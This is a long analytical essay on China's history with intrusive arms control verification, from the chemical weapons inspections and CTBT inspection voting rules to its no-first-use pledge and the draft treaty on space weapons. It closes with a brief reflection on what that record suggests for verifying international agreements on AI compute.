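# China's record on intrusive verification in arms control, and what it predicts for the monitoring of AI

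## What verification means and how far it can reach into a country

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps such an agreement. Verification is intrusive when it requires foreign people or instruments inside a country or a sensitive site. The People's Republic of China has faced demands for intrusive verification since it became a nuclear power in 1964. Its responses have ranged from hosting inspectors at chemical plants to refusing to disclose how many nuclear warheads it has. That record is now relevant to AI because governments and researchers are discussing agreements to limit or slow some kinds of AI development. Any such agreement that included China would again raise the question of who may inspect what on Chinese territory.

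China does not dispute this definition. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) uses much the same one in its handbook *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), and a panel of sixteen government experts agreed on similar wording by consensus in 2007. The panel included Zhang Yan, then head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry. In their report, *Verification in all its aspects* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2008), the experts also wrote that the needs of verification have to be balanced against "legitimate national security and commercial proprietary concerns". Most disputes over verification are about where that balance lies.

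Verification does not need to detect every violation, and no system does. UNIDIR's standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Even a modest chance of detection can deter a party that fears the consequences of being caught. But parties that regard each other as enemies want a higher chance, and they also have the most reason to keep each other's inspectors out.

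### A ladder of intrusiveness

Methods of verification differ most in how much the inspected state has to open. From least to most, they run roughly as follows.

1. Watching from outside. States use their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. The state under observation need not do anything, although it can help. Under the first START treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow each agreed to open the roofs of their missile silos on request, so that the other side's satellites could count the missiles.

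2. Remote sensors on foreign soil. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) has a worldwide network of seismic, radionuclide, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations, the International Monitoring System, which registers nuclear explosions. Some of the stations are in China, including one for infrasound at Kunming that won certification in August 2025. They can pick up a Chinese test as well as anyone else's, but they reveal little about whatever else goes on nearby.

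3. Data declarations. A state reports what it has and where. Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), for instance, declares each year the plants that work with certain chemicals. No foreigner enters, but the state has committed itself to an account that others can test.

4. Routine inspection of declared sites. Inspectors make regular visits to places that the state itself has declared, and the visit implies no accusation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the CWC, does this at chemical plants. DESNZ, the British energy department, explains in its guidance that most declared industrial sites are eligible for a visit and that the purpose is to check the declarations first hand.

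5. Challenge inspection. One party suspects another of a violation and requests a short-notice visit to a site, which the suspect may never have declared. The CWC provides for this too.

6. Access to the weapon itself. Under the treaty of 1987 that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could x-ray missile canisters to see which type of missile was inside. Even this stopped short of the design of the nuclear warhead, which is about the most closely guarded object a state owns.

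The order is only approximate. A secretive government may find it harder to declare the location of its missiles than to host a seismometer, and UNIDIR points out that a machine can be more intrusive than a human visitor. The methods also support one another. Inspectors use declarations to decide where to go, and an odd result on a routine visit, combined with a satellite image, may prompt a challenge inspection.

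The largest increase in intrusiveness is from routine to challenge inspections. Under routine inspections, a government chooses which sites to declare and can prepare for visits. If it meant to cheat, it would presumably do so at an undeclared site. Only a right to visit undeclared sites addresses that possibility, and a government that grants that right no longer controls which of its sites foreigners may ask to see.

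### How a challenge inspection works

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the CWC's procedure and its deadlines. The requesting state names the site, giving coordinates to the nearest second if it can. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. If it objects to the requested boundary, it has 24 hours from the team's arrival to propose another, and it must bring the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of arrival. The two sides may then negotiate the boundary for up to 72 more hours. If they don't agree, the inspected state's version stands, but it must still provide some access inside the originally requested boundary within 108 hours of the team's arrival.

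During those four and a half days, the inspectors can log and photograph vehicles leaving the site and take air and soil samples along its outer edge. Whether that wait is short enough depends on what there is to hide and how easily it can be moved.

Under some treaties, a requested inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it. Others require a vote to approve it, and China fought hard over that rule in the test-ban talks. Such inspections are rare under either rule. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the idea "uncharted territory" 23 years after the CWC took effect.

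### Managed access, and the inspector as spy

The evidence inspectors need to verify compliance may also be useful to spies. A team that visits a military base to count one kind of missile will see the other equipment parked there, and a team that samples a chemical plant may learn how a company makes its products. This can happen even when inspectors are honest, and some may not be. A government can also request a challenge inspection as a cover for collecting unrelated secrets. Chinese officials have long been aware of this danger. In a 2000 statement, available online as the Nautilus Institute's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Chinese government asked for "concrete measures aimed at preventing the abuse of verification" in any inspection system for biological weapons.

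The standard way to protect unrelated secrets during an inspection is managed access, which lets the inspected state shield them while giving inspectors enough access to judge compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to whether chemicals listed in the convention are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them or, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into part of a site.

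A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may cite national security to protect something, but not to conceal a violation.

Engineers can build the same compromise into an instrument. The x-ray machine for missile canisters had limited resolution so that it could show the type of missile without revealing sensitive design details.

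Devices of this kind work when inspectors can check compliance without learning the secret. A test can show whether a sample contains a banned chemical without revealing how the plant makes its products. These devices fail when the fact to be verified is itself the secret. If a country relies on an adversary not knowing how many warheads it has or where they are, any inspection that establishes those facts weakens its security.

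### Disclosure and contacts without checking

Two other practices are often discussed alongside verification, and Beijing tends to be more comfortable with both. One is transparency, meaning information a state chooses to publish about itself. Nobody has a right to check it, and the state can stop publishing. China took part in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms imports and exports, from 1992 to 1997, then suspended its reports in protest at American entries for arms sales to Taiwan. It has since resumed reporting. In 2000, Gill and Medeiros noted in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that China's earlier reports had also left out some transfers that appeared in other countries' submissions. Under a verification system, someone would have had the right to ask about those omissions.

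The other practice is confidence-building, which covers contacts and notifications that lower the risk of alarm. In September 2024 China told several countries in advance that it would launch an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. Such a notice can prevent panic, but it does not show how many of these missiles China has. Contacts are also easy to stop. According to Gill and Medeiros, port visits and officer exchanges were the first to stop when relations with Washington worsened, as they did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

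Beijing considers transparency about intentions more important than transparency about numbers. Its main example is no first use, its pledge since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. This is a declaratory pledge, meaning a promise about conduct or intent with no agreed means of checking it. Foreign governments may have good reasons to believe it, but they cannot verify it.

### What China has joined

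China came late to arms control treaties. The government in Taipei held China's UN seat until 1971, and in the 1960s Beijing denounced such agreements as a fraud that let the two superpowers keep their weapons while denying them to others. China changed course mostly in the 1990s, when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the CWC and the CTBT, all of which it had "previously lambasted" for years, according to Gill and Medeiros.

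For the dates up to 2005 there is an official record, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008). A UN disarmament centre for Asia has exact days and some later entries in UNRCPD's *China*. The main steps are these:

| Date | Step | Foreign inspectors in China? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1964 | First nuclear test, and the no-first-use pledge | No |
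| 1973–74 | Signs and ratifies a protocol to Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty | No |
| December 1983 | Joins the Outer Space Treaty | No |
| 1984 | Joins the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | No; the BWC has no inspection system |
| September 1989 | Safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect | Yes, at civilian nuclear sites that China volunteers |
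| March 1992 | Joins the NPT | No new right; the treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards |
| September 1996 | Signs the CTBT, which it has not ratified | Only if the treaty enters into force |
| April 1997 | Ratifies the CWC, four days before it takes effect | Yes, both routine and challenge inspection |
| March 2002 | Additional Protocol with the IAEA takes effect | Chiefly a duty to report nuclear cooperation with states that lack nuclear weapons |
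| August 2015 | Ratifies a protocol to Central Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty | No |
| July 2020 | Joins the Arms Trade Treaty | No |
| October 2023 | Ratifies the UN Firearms Protocol | No |

Safeguards, in the IAEA's sense, are the inspections and accounting by which the agency tries to detect diversion of nuclear material.

The number of treaties China has joined is a poor guide to how much inspection it accepts. Most of them constrain it little. Gill and Medeiros observe that agreements such as those on outer space and the seabed put no real limit on its nuclear arsenal. They call the CTBT the first multilateral treaty in which China agreed to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities, and the CWC the second. Nothing China joined after 2002 gave foreigners a new right to inspect its territory, though hardly any treaty available in those years contained one.

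China's State Council Information Office published the current official statement of China's position, the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, on 27 November 2025. It was the first on arms control in twenty years. Its annex has 26 entries, but only three of the arrangements listed there provide for foreign inspectors on Chinese soil: IAEA safeguards, the CWC and the dormant CTBT.

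A white paper is better evidence of how a government wants its policy to be seen than of how it would respond to a request for inspections. In this one, the State Council Information Office calls for an effective verification mechanism for the BWC, an "internationally verifiable" ban on making fissile material for weapons, and verifiable cuts by the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. But when it discusses China's own nuclear forces, it says that each state should decide on transparency voluntarily, in light of its own conditions, and that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* warned that the document might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but added that such detail was never likely.

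In the white paper's few paragraphs on military AI, Beijing asks for human control over weapons and an international framework with broad support, but does not mention verification. An agreement to restrain AI would need verification and would have to deal with compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centers, which hold commercial secrets and possibly military ones. China has let inspectors into chemical plants but kept them away from its warheads. A data center is neither kind of site, so it is unclear whether this record predicts what Beijing would allow in AI.

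## Pledges without inspection, from no first use to weapons in space

A government that makes a declaratory pledge like no first use keeps its weapons and promises not to use them in a certain way. A verified limit requires it to give up some of what others can find and count, such as missiles, silos or tonnes of a chemical. Replacing them would take time, during which the other parties might notice.

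A treaty can also be a pledge without inspection. Ratification makes the promise legally binding, but it doesn't give the parties a way to find out whether the others intend to keep it. Several of China's arms control proposals are for treaties of this kind.

### No first use and the proposals built on it

China announced its no-first-use policy on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (Chinese government, 1995) gives the standard wording, that China will not use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". China also promises never to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. *China and the International Debate on No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Zhao, 2022) describes China as the only nuclear-armed country whose no-first-use policy is unconditional.

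China has spent decades asking the other nuclear powers to join its pledge of no first use, and has obtained only statements. In January 1994 it sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty on mutual no first use. That September, Russia and China agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. In 1998 the United States agreed with China only on not aiming strategic nuclear weapons at each other. All five powers declared in May 2000 that their nuclear weapons were not aimed at any country, and their leaders repeated this in January 2022. Nobody outside a missile force can check a statement about aiming, because a missile's target is a setting that its operators can change without moving anything.

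China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed the treaty again in July 2024, in its *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Under the draft elements, each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party, and would support a separate treaty protecting countries without nuclear weapons. The treaty would have unlimited duration, but a party could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. The elements include no notice period for withdrawal, no changes to any party's forces and no verification.

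The *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), written by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, presents no first use as part of a "logical first step" towards preventing nuclear war. At the UN on 16 October 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, again asked for early negotiations, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：核武器用不得 核战争打不得* (2026).

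### The draft treaty on weapons in space

China and Russia took the same approach to space. In 2008, at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva, they proposed a treaty against placing weapons there. They submitted a revised text in June 2014, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft treaty on prevention of the placement of weapons in outer space* (2014). Parties would promise not to put any weapon in space and not to use or threaten force against one another's satellites.

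Article V deals with verification in a single sentence. The parties recognise that they need measures to verify compliance, "which may form the subject of an additional protocol". Until then they may adopt transparency measures voluntarily.

Under the draft, a state that suspects a violation can demand clarification, then consultations, then a meeting of the parties, which may rule that a violation has occurred and take the matter to the UN General Assembly or Security Council. But no one could inspect a payload before launch, so the parties would have to rely on evidence from their own satellites and intelligence services. Both sponsors of the draft also hold a veto in the Security Council.

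In *PPWT*, a set of slides from the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, Liu defends this design by arguing that a treaty can do without verification, and cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention as proof. Liu adds that the draft is meant to ban behaviour "rather than the weapon itself", and that starting negotiations would create the conditions for verification. The biological convention is an awkward example because Beijing now wants to add a verification mechanism to it.

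The United States rejected the draft at once. The American official Frank Rose objected that it had no effective verification and did not cover ground-based anti-satellite weapons, according to *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* (Gandenberger, 2014). That September the American ambassador, Robert Wood, added that it would not prohibit states from possessing, testing or stockpiling weapons they could later put in space (Gandenberger, 2014). The omission of ground-based weapons suited China, which had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in 2007. Under the draft, China could have kept such missiles as long as it never fired them at another party's satellite or threatened to.

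The draft's definition of a space weapon creates a further problem, which a protocol might not fix. It covers objects "produced or converted" to do damage, so whether a satellite counts as a weapon depends partly on its purpose. A satellite that can grip another one to repair it can probably also break it, and even an inspector with full access to the hardware might be unable to tell which purpose was intended.

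This draft is probably the closest precedent for AI among China's pledges. It concerns a technology with both civilian and military uses. Because Beijing helped write it, it also shows more of China's preferences than a treaty that China joined late. China and Russia put the prohibition first and left verification to later talks.

### The case for putting intentions first

Chinese officials and scholars have reasons for this order besides wanting to avoid inspectors. One is their view of what makes a nuclear arsenal dangerous. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, writes that mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a country is by whether it would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. Neither can be determined by counting the country's warheads.

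Another argument is that disclosure favours the stronger side. If two rivals each publish the number and location of their missiles, the one with thousands of accurate warheads gains a target list, while the one with a few hundred learns little it can use and gives up some of the secrecy that kept its own missiles safe. Li made a version of this point in October 2026, when he said that China's nuclear forces are on a different scale from those of America and Russia and that no single template for transparency fits everyone (Xinhua, *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策*, 2026).

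By 2024 Chinese officials were also saying that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024). Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, proposes starting with talks among the five powers, followed by a joint political statement and then a treaty. His proposal appears in *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals*, a collection from IISS (2024), a London think tank. If all five promised not to use nuclear weapons first, he argues, nuclear war among them would never break out, and America and Russia might stop keeping missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack.

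That is true if everyone keeps the promise. Dai says that dialogue builds trust, but does not otherwise explain how any of the five would come to rely on the other four to keep it.

If China resists transparency because its nuclear force is vulnerable, it should resist less as the force becomes harder to destroy. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, who suggested in 2025 that China might soon reach that point and become more willing to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Official texts show little sign of such a change yet. In its working paper of April 2026, the foreign ministry still wanted any transparency measures to be voluntary.

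### The reply, and where it goes too far

Amy Woolf, an American arms control specialist, answers Dai in the same IISS collection. She argues that any state could reverse its pledge at any time and would probably keep the forces and plans to do so. The American standard requires verification to reveal a violation early enough to deny the violator its military benefit. The first sign that a state had broken a no-first-use pledge could be a nuclear explosion. Woolf also thinks a pledge could do harm if governments believed it, because the fear of nuclear escalation makes them more cautious about starting conventional wars.

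*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines how rivals reacted to the no-first-use pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. It starts from the idea that a signal is convincing when sending it would hurt a state that did not mean it, and a bare promise would do almost no such harm. Rivals believed the pledges only when relations were already fairly good or when the country making the pledge was unable to strike first anyway.

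American officials have doubted China's no-first-use pledge. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said he could drive a truck through the policy, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a study from an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Zhao writes that American strategists tend to expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war.

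China's no-first-use pledge has done little to change American planning, but it may have shaped China's own. For decades China had a small arsenal and kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which suits a country that plans only to retaliate. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general quoted by Mount (2024), argued that China would need a far larger arsenal to abandon the policy. But poverty and technical limits could explain the small arsenal just as well, and the pledge may only have described what China was able to do.

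The work by Talmadge and her colleagues also partly supports Beijing's argument. If belief in the pledge depends on good relations, Chinese officials are right that politics comes first. But then the pledge adds little reassurance beyond what good relations already provide.

### What Chinese deployments show about no first use

Satellites might reveal some preparations for a first strike, though not a government's intentions. Cheng lists signs that would point to a shift away from no first use. The table includes these signs and also covers launch on warning, which she treats separately.

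| What outsiders can look for | No first use is more credible if | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | China stores them apart from missiles | About 24 mounted on missiles, by a Swedish institute's estimate of 2024 |
| Alert status | Forces stay at low readiness in peacetime | The Pentagon reported in 2024 that part of the missile force was at heightened readiness |
| Launch on warning | China could fire only after absorbing an attack | The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos for this purpose |
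| Exercises | They begin with an enemy nuclear strike | They still do, including practice under radioactive contamination |
| Official texts | The pledge appears in full | Missing from a 2013 defence white paper, present in those of 2019 and 2025 |

The row on launch on warning has changed most. The Pentagon calls the Chinese version early-warning counterstrike, in which China would detect incoming missiles and fire its own before the first one exploded. In 2021 researchers at the Federation of American Scientists and other groups revealed three new, unannounced silo fields with room for up to 320 launchers. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that the missiles in the loaded silos were "very likely" there for early-warning counterstrike, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. According to The Tribune, the same Pentagon report credits China with satellites that can detect a launch within 90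 seconds and alert a command centre in three or four minutes. The report also describes a test in December 2024 in which Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession.

In its November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that China is improving.

None of this breaks the pledge as Beijing understands it, since a missile fired on warning is still retaliation. But if the warning were false, China would use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating. Cheng quotes an estimate by the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen that China's leaders might have only a couple of minutes to decide.

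Launch on warning also removes a partial outside check on China's no-first-use pledge, because a missile that is ready to retaliate within minutes is equally ready to strike first. While warheads were kept in storage, crews had to take them out and mount them before China could strike at all. That took time, and foreign satellites had some chance of seeing it. China never offered this delay as a form of verification, but it was the closest the pledge came to having any.

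Cheng nevertheless concludes that China still adheres to no first use, in doctrine and in practice, and the evidence supports her better than it supports Admiral Richard. A country that feared a disarming attack would want the same silos, satellites and drills as one that was planning a first strike. A loaded silo holds a missile, but not necessarily a warhead. An exercise that began with a Chinese first strike, or more officials arguing for dropping the policy, would be better evidence of first-strike planning, but Cheng finds neither. She does think Chinese leaders would probably consider abandoning the pledge if the regime's survival were at stake.

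The texts are weaker evidence than the hardware. When the 2013 white paper omitted the no-first-use pledge, the British analyst James Acton noted that the wording on China's commitment had also changed from "is adhering" to "has adhered". Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese general, replied that the paper simply had a different format, and later papers restored the pledge. A 2004 Chinese missile force manual is harder to explain away, because it reaffirms no first use but also lists situations in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats, including conventional attacks on nuclear and energy plants.

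China could make the pledge much more credible by keeping its warheads in storage and letting foreigners confirm this. But it would then have to reveal where the warheads are.

### Whether other powers do the same

The United States seems to insist on verification only for legally binding promises, so its objections to the space draft do not show that it always demands verification where China does not. In the same statement in which he faulted the draft, Rose said that the United States would consider binding space agreements only if they were "equitable, effectively verifiable" and good for national security, and that it had seen none that met these conditions. He preferred voluntary measures such as an international code of conduct, which, like the draft, would involve no inspections.

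The Outer Space Treaty is an exception even to that rule. The United States belongs to the treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. According to NTI's summary, parties agree to report on their space activities as far as is "feasible and practicable". The treaty gives nobody a right to inspect a satellite, so Liu was correct to use it as a precedent.

Russia has gone further than the United States in both making and dropping pledges. The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982. Moscow repudiated the policy in 1993, when its conventional forces had declined and it wanted nuclear weapons to compensate, as Nikolai Sokov recalls in the IISS collection. Russia has since promised not to be the first to place weapons in space, and it told the Conference on Disarmament that the idea came from the draft treaty with China, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Holds Public Plenary*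 (2014). Woolf doubts that any of the five powers would disclose enough about its launch plans for others to verify a no-first-use treaty.

Beijing does not object to verification of other countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated its call for verifiable cuts by the largest nuclear powers and, in the working paper of April 2026, asked for stronger international verification of Japan's nuclear activities.

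Nuclear powers therefore commonly prefer pledges where inspection would hurt them. But Washington and Moscow also accepted verified limits on their nuclear missiles, with on-site inspections, while China has never accepted a verified limit on the size of its nuclear force. The two superpowers did so when their arsenals were roughly equal. China's arsenal has never been close to equal to either of theirs, so its nuclear record cannot show whether it would do the same if it were.

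## On-site inspection in the nuclear test ban, which China signed and never ratified

In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions and would put a verified limit on developing new weapons. Outsiders can check a promise not to test much more easily than a promise not to strike first, because an underground explosion shakes the ground and may leak radioactive gas. Signals detected from a distance can be ambiguous, though, so the negotiators also wanted inspectors to be able to visit the place they came from. This meant that foreign inspectors might visit Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, at a rival's request.

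The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. Zou (1998), in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, calls these the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. Late in the talks, Zou writes, China insisted on protection against abuse of on-site inspections and on the treaty taking effect only once every country able to test had joined. The argument about abuse shaped the inspection rules, which nobody has ever used, in large part because of the condition on membership.

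### Red light and green light

If a country suspected a nuclear test and asked for an inspection, an Executive Council of member states would decide on the request. The final treaty gave the council 51 seats. Negotiators disagreed about which voting rule it should use. Under "red light" voting, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, so an abstention favors the inspection. Under "green light" voting, it goes ahead only if enough members vote to approve it, so an abstention counts against the inspection.

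The United States wanted inspections to start quickly. In June 1995 it proposed splitting each inspection into two phases, according to *Unfinished Business*, a UNIDIR history of the talks (Johnson 2009). In the first phase, inspectors would fly over the area, look around and take seismic and radiation readings. They would start within seven days if possible, unless two-thirds of the council voted to stop them. The second phase would be longer, could include drilling, and would need approval by a simple majority.

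China accepted the idea of inspecting in two phases but wanted the council to vote its approval before each. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report from Geneva during the talks, remarked that this "rather undermined" the American purpose. China proposed starting with up to three days of compulsory consultation, in which the accused country could explain itself, and up to three weeks to consider the request and prepare. Two-thirds of the council would then have to approve a visit of at most 15 days. A more intrusive visit of up to 30 days would need another two-thirds vote.

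The delay mattered because some of the evidence disappears. An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, which can seep to the surface. One form, xenon-133, has a half-life of five days, so about 38% remains after one week and about 5% after three. China's own experts said during the talks that xenon-133 would be gone after two weeks. Inspectors who came later could still look for argon-37, which decays seven times more slowly, or for craters and underground cavities. But whatever Beijing's reason for proposing it, China's timetable could have deprived inspectors of some of their best evidence.

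China also wanted to restrict the evidence a country could cite when requesting an inspection. Stephen Ledogar, the American negotiator, had instructions to make all intelligence admissible, including intercepted communications and reports from human sources. China wanted to exclude national intelligence altogether and rely on the treaty's own sensors. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, called such intelligence "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective".

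Sha had a recent example in the *Yin He*, a Chinese cargo ship bound for Iran. In 1993 American personnel, with Saudi help, boarded it and searched for ingredients of chemical weapons, but found none. Sha also objected on grounds of equality, because only a few countries own spy satellites and the rest would have to trust their account of what the pictures showed. Many developing countries shared this worry, although ACRONYM found that most of them cared more about limiting the abuse of intelligence than banning its use.

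China lost most of this argument. The treaty lets a country cite any relevant information gathered in line with generally recognised principles of international law, a phrase that negotiators understood to exclude espionage. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, stated for the record that verification would fully respect sovereignty. China had also wanted a long delay between a request and the inspectors' arrival, but the treaty allows no more than a week.

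### Thirty votes of fifty-one

Once a rival could base a request on its own intelligence, the vote in the council became China's main protection. ACRONYM had predicted in April 1996 that the talks might end in a trade, with intelligence allowed in return for a "green light" rule, under which an inspection would need the council's approval. Ramaker's draft treaty of 28 May proposed approval by simple majority, and his revised text of 28 June kept it. Ledogar's delegation said it could accept that. Sha said China could not, because sending inspectors was a matter of substance and so needed a majority of at least two-thirds.

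The United States had publicly opposed reopening the text, but it did not want China to walk out as India was doing. In direct talks, Sha lowered his demand from two-thirds to three-fifths after learning that Britain, France and Russia would accept that threshold. The two sides settled on "at least 30 affirmative votes", slightly under three-fifths. According to Johnson, this was the only substantive change to the June text, and it infuriated India because nobody would reopen the treaty to discuss India's own proposals.

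The table applies the main proposals to a council of 51 members.

| Rule | Who proposed or favoured it | The inspection proceeds | Members needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, three-quarters to stop | Iran, for an opening phase based on the treaty's own sensors | Unless 39 vote against | 39 |
| Red light, two-thirds to stop | United States, for the opening phase | Unless 34 vote against | 34 |
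| Green light, simple majority | Ramaker's drafts | If 26 vote in favour | 26 |
| Green light, 30 votes | The final treaty | If 30 vote in favour | 22 |
| Green light, two-thirds | China, for each phase | If 34 vote in favour | 18 |
| Green light, three-quarters | An option that India and Pakistan supported | If 39 vote in favour | 13 |

The change from red to green helped China more than the last-minute amendment did. It cut the number of members needed to block an inspection from 34 to 26 and made every abstention count as a vote against. The amendment then cut the number to 22. Under China's own proposal, 18 members could have blocked an inspection, and they would have had two chances to do so.

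Sha feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber China on the council. A seating plan from the spring of 1996 gave a third of the seats to Europe and North America, which would be 17 on a council of 51. If all 17 supported an inspection request, they would need nine more votes under Ramaker's rule and 13 under the final one. To block the request under the final rule, China would need 21 other members to withhold their approval.

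The voting threshold gives China some protection, but under the treaty it signed, 30 other governments could still send inspectors to its nuclear test site over its objection. China's demand for a second vote also mostly failed. Once an inspection has begun, it can continue for 60 days, and the council can stop it early only by a majority vote or on the inspectors' own recommendation. Drilling needs separate approval, as does an extension of up to 70 days. The inspected country can limit what inspectors see through managed access, and a country that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the inspection.

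Russia, Israel, India and Pakistan, like China, preferred a green light, meaning that an inspection would need a vote to approve it. Israel, a close American ally, also wanted a two-thirds majority and ten days of compulsory consultation, because it feared that its neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. All these countries had nuclear sites to protect. The United States, Britain and France did too, but they worried less about which countries would request inspections.

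### Satellites, gas detectors and the ground near Lop Nur

China asked for more monitoring in some respects, so its positions on the monitoring network do not suggest that it simply wanted less. It proposed an internationally funded network of satellites to watch for nuclear explosions, and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off.

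Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive. Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the design of the network, calculated that 18 satellites would add $2.7 billion to its cost. China replied that putting sensors on 45 of the communications satellites Motorola was about to launch would do the job for about $50 million. Only Pakistan supported the satellite plan. The pulse sensors attracted wider interest, but experts doubted that software could distinguish a bomb from lightning. The treaty includes neither the satellites nor the pulse sensors.

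The proposal fitted China's objection to national intelligence. Satellites owned by the treaty organisation would have given every member the kind of information the United States already had, and would have weakened the American case for relying on its own intelligence. They would also have been useful to China, which had less of this technology.

China opposed two kinds of sensor that most other countries wanted. Infrasound stations pick up the very low-frequency sound of an explosion in the atmosphere, and China considered them unnecessary if there were satellites. It withdrew the objection when it gave up on the satellites. It also objected to detectors for noble gases such as xenon, saying they would add greatly to the cost and would detect an underground test only from very close by. Every other delegation in the expert group disagreed. In the final bargaining, China accepted the detectors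 at 40 of the network's 80 radionuclide stations.

Later events weakened China's technical argument. When North Korea tested a small device underground in October 2006, a detector at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon from the explosion. China later developed its own noble-gas equipment, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that China had donated two detectors to the treaty organisation's 2014 inspection exercise.

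The dispute that most directly concerned Chinese territory began in January 1996, when delegations thought the monitoring network was nearly settled. Russia asked for extra seismic and radionuclide stations near the nuclear powers' test sites, arguing that its own site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, was monitored more closely than the American site in Nevada. Russia's main target was the United States, but China objected most strongly. It said that monitoring of its test site at Lop Nur was already better than the world average and that anything more would be "excessive and unacceptable".

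American diplomats got round the objection by agreeing to move one planned station from California to Nevada, and to upgrade a station in Kazakhstan and move it closer to the Chinese border. Neither change required China's formal consent, and China never agreed to the closer monitoring of Lop Nur that resulted. A British official told Johnson that Sha insisted no station in China would move to satisfy the Russians, but that Sha then stayed out of the discussion about stations elsewhere.

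By the summer of 1996 China had also dropped its demand that the treaty permit nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. In *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom*, written as the talks were ending, Johnson (1996) suspected that this demand had always been a smokescreen, which China could make a show of abandoning while holding firm on inspections. She also thought that several of China's early proposals were placeholders. If so, counting China's concessions overstates how much it gave up.

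China gave way on the kinds of instruments in the network and on a station across the border, but it fought longest over the conditions under which foreigners could enter its territory. The one late amendment it won concerned those conditions.

### Why China signed

China had said in October 1993 that it wanted a treaty no later than 1996, but it kept testing until the negotiations were nearly over. It carried out its 44th test on 8 June 1996 and announced that it would conduct only one more. It conducted that test on 29 July, the day the conference met again to finish the treaty, and began a moratorium on testing the next day.

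By then China was isolated. Russia, the United States and Britain had stopped testing by the end of 1992. France had resumed in September 1995, which drew most of the world's anger away from China, but it finished in January 1996. Gill and Medeiros point out that this left China as the only country still testing as talks on a ban neared their end.

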